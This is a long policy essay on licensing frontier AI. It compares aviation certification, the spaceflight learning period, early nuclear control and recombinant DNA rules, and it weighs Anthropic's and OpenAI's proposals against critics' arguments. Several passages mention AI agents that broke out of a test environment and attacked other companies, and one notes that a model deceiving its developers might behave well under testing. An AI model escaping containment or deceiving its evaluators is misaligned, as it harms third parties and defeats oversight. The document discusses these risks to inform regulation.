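Aircraft cross borders, so a national certificate is of little use unless other countries accept it. Fifty-two states addressed this in the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 members. ICAO sets minimum standards but leaves each state to certify its own aircraft, airlines and pilots. Other members must recognise a state's certificates if its requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Since 1999 ICAO has also audited whether each state has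 the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise its industry properly.

ICAO cannot fine a country or ground an airline. Instead, states enforce its standards by limiting access to their airspace and markets. The FAA assesses foreign regulators against ICAO's standards, and airlines from a country whose regulator fails cannot add routes to the United States. Mexico's regulator failed in 2021, and the country's airlines could not expand their American services until 2023. The European Union goes further and bars airlines it considers unsafe from its airspace.

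Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar division of labour for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions (countries and their systems of regulation) rather than companies or models. A certified country would license its own developers under rules that met the international standard. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified jurisdictions if AI had played a part in the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised AI chips. Belfield's later plan for chips relies on the same pressure.

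Jurisdictional certification avoids one of the obstacles of 1946. Foreign officials would examine a country's regulator, so governments would not have to open their most valuable laboratories to a rival's inspectors. But the penalties would be harder to apply than in aviation. An aircraft has a registration mark, while a car part or a drug carries no trace of the model that helped design it. Shutting out Chinese goods would also cost the United States far more than shutting out Mexican airlines did.

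The Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft, and Trager and colleagues confined their proposal to civilian AI. A government could therefore be certified for its civilian regulation and still run an unlicensed model in its military.

### Anthropic's version for AI

Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of an FAA for AI, runs Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted compulsory tests for the most capable models, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

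Amodei had not always wanted licensing. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, and rules written then might have missed the important ones while creating pointless paperwork. Anthropic therefore supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei changed his mind after Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed that AI had become a serious risk to cybersecurity. His case for licensing rests more on evidence of harm than on the precautionary reasoning of those who want a halt, and he concedes that waiting was right for a time.

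Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover developers who train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That amount of computing is ten times what the draft treaty would allow anyone to use. Developers would test for four risks:

- biological weapons
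- offensive cyber operations
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could make the other three worse

The companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They would also have to give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and to unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate the evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random.

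Anthropic offered options for an agency's power to block models but did not choose between them. The agency might act if a company had skipped an evaluation, hired an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It might also act if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then fine the company, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it from relying on its own judgement of the risk.

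Under type certification, an airliner stays on the ground until the FAA approves it, whereas under Anthropic's options a developer could release a model unless the agency found one of the listed violations. The regulator would therefore have to act to stop a release.

OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, gave the regulator even less power. It proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but have no power to approve or block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision mark-up of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objected that this rule would be weakest when the regulator was most overloaded, and suggested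 a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The company would still have to publish the findings and its response, and might be liable for severe harm afterwards. Khan thought this workable for most risks, but liability cannot undo a catastrophe.

Anthropic's commitment to blocking looked weaker once the company put it into legislative language. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Imminent risk is a demanding standard for a product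 that nobody has used yet, and the FAA can withhold a certificate without showing that a crash is about to happen.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the text did not include everything the company wanted and that some of its newer ideas were not ready for legislation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

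### From release to training

A release licence protects only against dangers that begin with release. That covers most of the danger from an airliner, which threatens few people while it sits in a factory, but less of the danger from AI. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July attacked other companies from inside a developer's systems, and no release licence would have stopped them.

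In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave that incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Amodei proposed that each leading company host a team of outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would examine how it trained its models as well as the finished product. Some bank supervisors already work this way, inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting such a team.

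On 30 November, Amodei turned these ideas into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). As Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would carry out compulsory tests, and the government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Legislation would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself and moderate how fast the whole industry advanced.

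The speed limit might be a waiting period before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will introduce its own 14-day wait, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Stanton reported that the company has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work.

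These proposals go well beyond aircraft certification. The FAA does not decide when Boeing may begin designing its next aircraft or which tools its engineers may use. In June, Amodei wrote that stricter rules might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that governments should not act prematurely. Five months later he wanted some of those rules. He still rejected a pause, but a government with the power to block training could impose one, which brings licensing closer to international control than it was in June.

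### What US law requires

No US federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, after postponing a nearly identical one in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order requires officials to set up a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary for developers, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. The order's mandatory duties apply to the government. The Treasury and two security agencies must create a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and one of those agencies must issue binding instructions to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems.

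Carahsoft's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary from a government technology supplier, reports that the order also rules out any new compulsory licence or preclearance for models. That fits the opening of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, where the president credits American leadership partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. An executive order cannot stop Congress from passing a licensing law, but this order shows that the president is unlikely to sign one.

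Voluntary commitments have filled some of the gap. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Amodei welcomed it as support for something like embedded evaluators.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have led the main effort in Congress. Their first draft, in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, a House committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

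The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary lists no requirement for approval before release. After the OpenAI breach, another House member, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee session in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

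Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto whatever they passed unless enough Republicans joined them to override him.

### Can anyone test AI like an aircraft?

Aircraft engineers know most of the ways an aircraft can fail from a century of studying failures, and they have tests whose results regulators accept. AI developers have neither. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure two of the dangers at the centre of OpenAI's plan, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Both are also on Anthropic's list. There isn't even an agreed method for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Engineers can also calculate the chance of a catastrophe in an aircraft from the failure rates of parts such as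 hydraulic pumps. Nobody can do this for a model, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates.

Without accepted tests, the effect of licensing depends heavily on who carries the burden of proof. If companies must prove that a model is safe, an honest regulator may be unable to approve any powerful model, and licensing becomes the halt its advocates wanted to avoid. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, almost every model will be released. This problem rarely arises in aviation because the manufacturer and the FAA can agree beforehand on what counts as proof.

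Advocates can answer that aviation did not begin with good tests either. Regulators wrote the rules as they learned, and they still use special conditions to handle novel designs one at a time. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist yet, and wants public or pooled funding to build one. The advocates' answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, since a tester can watch whether a model breaks into a computer. It is less convincing for loss of control, because a model trying to deceive its developers may behave well during the test.

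Aviation regulators also learned from crashes, none of which threatened more than several hundred people on board and some on the ground. Missing a battery fault is tolerable if the regulator can ground 50 aircraft the next day. Models are harder to recall. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy and alter them, and the developer can no longer see what happens to them. Revoking the release then does little, so regulators have to make the right decision before release, with much weaker tests than the FAA has.

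### Does licensing protect the companies that already lead?

Critics say that established companies like licensing because they can afford it and newcomers cannot. The airliner market gives this claim some support. Boeing and Airbus build most large airliners, and although development costs explain much of their dominance, approval matters too. China's C919 entered service in 2023 with a Chinese certificate but no American or European one, which largely confined it to Chinese airlines.

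The usual reply is that the rules would apply only to the largest companies. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt any company that neither earned $500 million a year from AI nor spent $1 billion a year on research, and a start-up that builds products on someone else's model would need no licence. Khan is not persuaded by OpenAI's similar assurance, arguing that audits and evaluations would still work as a "tollbooth" when a smaller company tried to join the leaders, and that OpenAI had not specified the threshold or who would pay. Anthropic's thresholds partly meet that objection. A company that trains a frontier model already spends hundreds of millions of dollars, so the cost of an evaluation is unlikely to keep it out.

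The charge is harder to answer when it concerns who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that regulation should restrain the race between companies, but noted that Amodei's company was winning that race and was about to go public. Amodei replied, in effect, that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also agreed that nobody should rely on technology companies to regulate themselves. Even so, Anthropic's October draft shows how much can change when a principle is written into a bill, and a company that helps write the bill can lighten its own obligations.

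The same problem would continue after a law passed. Khan argues that whoever defines the tests decides what counts as dangerous, and that this influence would outlast any one law. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on measurements they supplied. Khan suggests the government could do the testing itself, since there are only about five leading developers. The draft House bill implied a budget of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the cost of computing to be less of a problem than the cost of hiring people whom the same companies want to employ.

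## The case against early control

Most opponents of early control accept that AI can do serious harm, but they object to binding rules that take effect before anyone has seen what the harm is. They make four independent arguments: governments do not yet know what to regulate, limits on who may build AI concentrate power, the leading companies shape the rules, and the nuclear comparison behind many proposals is misleading. Some of these critics want strict regulation of another kind.

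### Rules written in ignorance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest version of the first argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread at roughly the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, because companies must build products around it and reorganise their work before it has much effect. Its harms will then depend on how people use it, and regulators cannot list those uses in advance.

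Narayanan and Kapoor think early laws will often use the wrong categories. A legislature might label all of insurance "high-risk", even though one insurer uses AI to reject claims and another only to read scanned forms. If the law distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others, companies have little reason to develop intermediate forms of human oversight.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, gave a similar reason in September 2026 for the lack of federal legislation. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, he said technical progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. The proposals did go out of date quickly, but Congress never enacted them, so nobody knows whether they would have done harm.

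Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation behind the 2025 draft treaty, whose drafters think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a ban. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the estimates are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. They compare the danger with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further observation could settle whether it would hit. They want governments to fund research that might do the same for AI before restricting anyone's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people reject.

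The asteroid comparison is imperfect because astronomers can refine their estimate of an asteroid's orbit without bringing it any closer, while the decisive evidence about a dangerous AI system may come only after somebody has built it.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Their main example is computer security. Worms that spread through the early internet did billions of dollars of damage, and governments did not restrict access to computers in response. Software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at issuing fixes.

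The same approach works for biological weapons. A terrorist who gets advice from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These measures also work against terrorists who don't use AI.

Resilience does include some early rules. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help however AI turns out. They are more cautious about promoting competition and the open release of models, because those policies would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing them for now while staying ready to change course.

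In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify keeping some products off the market. They point out that automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders had better access to their own systems. That history is encouraging, but those tools mostly find flaws, while the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 broke into other companies. Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

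### The spaceflight learning period

The United States has already tried deliberately holding back regulation for a long period. In 2004, when private human spaceflight had barely begun, Congress barred the FAA from writing most safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft. This "learning period" was to last eight years, to let companies develop their spacecraft with fewer regulatory burdens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

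The ban is only partial. The FAA still licenses launches and re-entries to protect the public, and it sets basic requirements for crews. It may also regulate a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or nearly done so. Companies must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the spacecraft.

The original eight years ran out in 2012, and Congress has extended the ban several times. When the FAA set up a committee in 2023 to study possible rules, the ban was due to end that October, as Flying's *FAA Readies to Regulate Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reported. Congressional Research Service briefings from 2024 gave the end date as 9 March, then 11 May, then 1 January 2025. In December 2024 Congress moved it to 1 January 2028, where it remains.

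According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), companies had flown 51 missions with people aboard under FAA licences or permits by May 2025, and no passenger had died. The only death was that of a pilot on a 2014 test flight. The FAA wrote no new rules after that accident, and the investigators did not recommend any. But 51 flights are too few to show that the spacecraft are safe. NASA accepts a design for its own astronauts if the estimated risk of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270. Spacecraft with exactly that risk would have about a five-in-six chance of completing 51 flights without losing a crew.

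Companies were slow to use the time to agree on their own safety standards. In 2023 the FAA described their progress as "not as advanced as expected" and said that it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, advised Congress to let the ban expire. Karina Drees, who led the industry's trade association, warned that letting it expire could "inadvertently freeze development", as Axios' *Private human spaceflight regulation is up in the air* (2023) reported. In April 2025 an industry committee set up by the FAA found no urgent need for a new framework because the industry was still in an early phase.

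Congress set a date for ending the learning period but no test of whether the industry was ready. The FAA has proposed indicators of readiness but acknowledges that they lack specific, measurable metrics, so supporters of an extension can always say that the industry is too young. Rules would also take time to write after the learning period ended. In 2024 the FAA expected its first rules to take effect around April 2028 if the period ended in January 2025. A similar delay after the current deadline would put them in 2031, 27 years after Congress first decided to wait.

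The precedent gives limited support for waiting similarly with AI. Congress withheld protection only from people who had accepted the risk in writing, and the FAA continued to protect everyone else. Most potential victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack have not agreed to the risk. Early rules can also help an industry grow. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones, whose use expanded rapidly after the FAA set clear rules for them in 2016.

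### Fewer builders, more power

Licences, export controls and bans on open models all limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. They accept that a few developers are easier to watch than many, but object that those few gain power over everyone else, which is the leverage that early control is supposed to prevent.

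Opponents of early control also think concentration makes accidents and attacks worse. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that ran Microsoft Windows. Only the developers' staff would have the deep access that safety research needs. If a model then leaked, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences.

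Early control would also give governments more power. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals can match the leading models within months, so any limit would soon need a stricter one to support it. Officials might start by approving releases and end up deciding which research people may publish and where AI researchers may travel. The 2025 draft treaty gives some support to this prediction, since it would prohibit some research and monitor the people capable of doing it.

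Kapoor and Narayanan cite encryption as a historical warning. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" so that officials could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The case shows that officials can badly underestimate the benefits of a dual-use technology. It is less relevant to a technology that might cause a catastrophe before a court could review anything.

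Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no compromise can reconcile the central control needed to defend against a superintelligence with the wide spread of power needed to defend against people who misuse AI. The choice therefore depends on which danger is greater, which the concentration argument cannot establish.

### Who writes the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, makes the bluntest argument about regulatory capture, which happens when companies gain control over the rules of the regulator that supervises them. He called Amodei's November plan for legislation an obvious case of it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports him saying that the plan's requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially a company with a single family of models. A business that adapts many small models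 for its customers would have to pay those costs repeatedly.

Sacks had made a related complaint in October about Anthropic's draft bill, which treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. But the revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's published framework would exempt almost every business he wants to protect. His objection would be much stronger against a law that dropped those thresholds.

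People who favour regulation also worry about capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Timothy Noah called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah treats the danger of capture as a reason for somebody else to write the rules. Abandoning rules altogether is a poor response to that danger, because companies then decide for themselves what safety requires.

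### The September 2026 agreement

The Trump administration has so far left AI safety largely to the companies. In September Sacks said that it was up to developers to make sure their technology was safe, and that concern about AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems. They would also hire an independent auditor to check these controls and have a committee of each company's board review the results.

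The agreement is voluntary, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Duball reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and said outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that, according to the text, it may make sense to turn the promises into law over time.

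The first deadline is 31 December 2026, by which each company has agreed to form a safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held their first board reviews by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

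The early evidence on self-policing is mixed. OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, which suggests that a company can restrain itself under public pressure. But Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that the company had ignored employees' warnings about security months before the July breach. OpenAI now faces a class action over that breach. Many opponents of early rules prefer control through lawsuits, since courts act on harm that has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in lawsuits, but say it is often unclear who caused the harm, and that the threat of being sued can discourage useful work.

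### Why AI is unlike the bomb

Critics of the nuclear analogy object mainly to the first of the three positions, international control. Afina and Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House in June 2023, argues that inspectors can control nuclear weapons because nobody can make them without special materials, such as highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that a routine inspection can detect. AI, by contrast, is software that people use for almost everything.

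Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk. The OpenAI breach three years later does not prove that AI could end humanity, but it makes the loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical. Afina and Lewis still wanted governments to act, and suggested releasing AI products in stages, with risk assessments and audits, much as the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medicines.

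*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, September 2024) compares the two technologies in more detail. A country can run a nuclear power station without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those two activities. AI has no similar dividing line between peaceful and dangerous uses, because a model that helps chemists design drugs may also help a terrorist make a poison. Private companies also dominate the field, having built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

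Klyman and Piliero would therefore put more limits on what governments do with AI than on who has it. Their precedents include a 2015 pledge by the United States and China not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and a Cold War agreement under which American and Soviet ships gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Countries might give similar notice of large training runs. Agreements about conduct can outlast changes in technology, but they do little to restrain a private group that already has a dangerous model.

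The critics disagree about whether AI depends on a physical input that governments can control, as nuclear weapons depend on uranium. Klyman and Piliero think advanced chips are such an input, while Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no comparable bottleneck. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that scarce chips limit who can train a leading model. They don't limit who can copy a model that its developer has released openly, so nuclear-style inspection is a bad match for AI.

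### Harms that cannot be repaired

A policy of resilience works only if society can recover from the damage. Advocates of early control reply that society might not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence or an engineered pandemic, and that even a smaller disaster may be irreversible if its cause is a model that anyone can copy. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to encourage open models while staying ready to change course, because a government that stops encouraging open releases still cannot withdraw the models already on people's computers.

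Ignorance can also justify caution. Thompson's case rests on AI models gaining abilities their developers did not expect. Nobody can be confident that harms they cannot predict will be small enough to repair.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that organisations test a technology on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so mistakes will show up early. That may be true of customers, but the July breach started inside a developer's own test. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly, and predicts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. A jump that fast would leave regulators much less time to learn from small failures than they had with cars or aircraft.

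### Power also concentrates during a wait

The market for frontier models has few competitors even without licences, largely because training costs so much. This weakens the concentration argument, which compares a regulated market with a competitive one. Companies may reduce competition further by withholding models out of caution. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If the companies keep using those models themselves, their advantage over everyone else will grow even if no government restricts who may build AI.

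Waiting helps only if governments use the time to prepare, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, which are hard to get in Washington. Even transparency and audit requirements, which both sides support, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote in 2026. They warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience will eventually have to impose restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

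## Did early control stop private companies from setting the terms?

The cases that advocates of early control can cite are weaker evidence than they seem. The United States took nuclear fission into public ownership before a nuclear power industry existed. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments before any company had a product to sell, and Congress kept the country's telephone monopoly from owning satellite communications outright. For decades afterwards, no private company dictated terms to governments in any of these fields. But the biologists' rules did not apply to companies, and nuclear fission and satellite communications depended on the government from the start.

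### Nuclear fission: public ownership before an industry

Companies already ran much of the American bomb project in 1945. DuPont had built and operated the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, and Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. But the army owned the plants and was the only customer, so the companies had little to bargain with except their expertise.

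In August 1946, while diplomats were still arguing over the Baruch Plan, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. It made a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the sole owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell or move what they mined. They could also run the Commission's plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections.

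Congress also restricted patents, the usual way of turning an invention into leverage. It banned patents on anything useful only for making bomb material or weapons, cancelled existing ones and compensated their owners. Newman and Miller recall in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that no other part of the Act caused such a bitter fight, because this one set national security directly against private property.

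The Act stated that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and it was written in the expectation that Congress would revise it. Before licensing any commercial use, the Commission had to report to Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects, and Congress then had 90 days to consider the report. Licences could not be exclusive. Licensees had to share technical data that might help others to enter the business, and the Commission had to refuse or restrict any licence that might foster a monopoly.

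No company built a power reactor under these rules. Much of the information needed to build one was secret, and anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The secrecy restrained American companies but not the Soviet Union, which had penetrated the bomb project during the war (AI Safety Fundamentals, *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*).

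Eight years later, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors and patent many civilian inventions, but the government kept title to the fuel. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted an American industry. Congress dropped the requirement that the government own the fuel in 1964, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

The government owned all the nuclear fuel but still could not dictate terms to private companies. Reactor makers and electricity companies told Congress that they would not go ahead while a single accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant. In 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more from public funds and ruled out claims beyond the combined total. The companies did not control the technology, but they had leverage that rules about uranium could not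 remove, because the government wanted nuclear power stations and had decided that companies should build them.

### One agency as promoter and regulator

Public control also raises the question of who checks the public body. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons and promoted research from the beginning. After 1954 it also had to encourage private reactors and decide whether they were safe. Allen and Chan conclude in their study for the Belfer Center that governments must both promote and restrain commercial activity, but the Commission's record suggests that a single agency should not do both.

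The conflict appeared within two years. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers said they had too little information to be confident that it could run there without endangering the public. The Commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first kept the advisers' report from the public. Trade unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the companies would still have to show that the reactor was safe before running it. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

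Criticism of the Atomic Energy Commission grew as companies ordered much larger reactors. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had not properly considered the reactors' effects on the environment. The following year some of its own researchers testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and weapons and the promotion of nuclear power to a separate agency. But after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator.

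Public ownership kept private companies from setting the terms, but it did not make the government careful. The government's own plants had a worse record than the reactors it licensed. In 1949 operators at Hanford released radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside in a secret experiment, and residents did not find out until 1986. Cleaning up Hanford and the other weapons sites will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The comparison is not quite fair, because making plutonium for bombs is dirtier work than generating electricity, and the Cold War put everyone under pressure. But no outside regulator could stop work at the Commission's plants.

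### Recombinant DNA: rules that did not bind companies

In biology, the scientists doing the work acted first. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some worried about what they might create. In July 1974, when companies had barely entered the field, a committee of leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including any that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The letter had no legal force, but scientists appear to have complied.

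The pause lasted until February 1975, when 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories contained it and that a few experiments should wait. Nobody had yet seen any harm, so they based the precautions on how dangerous each type of experiment seemed (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

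The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these recommendations into detailed, stricter rules in June 1976. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) acknowledged that the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". The guidelines banned the deliberate release of altered organisms and some experiments, such as those using genes for potent toxins or DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms. Biological weapons were already illegal under the Biological Weapons Convention.

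For everything else, the guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and required a higher level as the possible danger increased. The committee assumed that DNA from animals closely related to humans was riskier, because it might carry viruses that could infect people.

| Level | What the laboratory needed | An experiment at this level |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Open benches and ordinary good practice | Inserting DNA from harmless bacteria that already swap genes with the host |
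| P2 | Limited access during the work, and safety cabinets for anything that sprayed many droplets into the air | Inserting DNA from most plants |
| P3 | Controlled entry, air flowing inwards, and all work with open vessels in safety cabinets | Inserting DNA from birds, or from mammals other than primates |
| P4 | A sealed building or zone with airlocks and showers, and gas-tight cabinets that staff reached into through attached gloves | Inserting DNA from adult primates |

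The bacteria provided a further barrier. Researchers had to use K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades and that does not usually settle in the human gut. Ordinary K-12 with approved carriers for the foreign DNA met the lowest level of biological containment, EK1. Riskier work, including the P3 and P4 examples in the table, required EK2, a deliberately weakened version that gave the inserted DNA no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. A still safer version, EK3, did not exist yet, but once it did, researchers could use it to work with primate DNA at P3 instead of P4.

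NIH had some reason to expect that even ordinary bacteria would die out if they escaped, because foreign DNA usually slows a cell's growth. It calculated that if altered bacteria made up 90 per cent of a population but grew 10 per cent more slowly than their natural rivals, they would shrink to one in a million after 207 generations, or less than nine days at one generation an hour. A gene that helped the bacteria, for instance by making them resistant to an antibiotic, could have the opposite effect.

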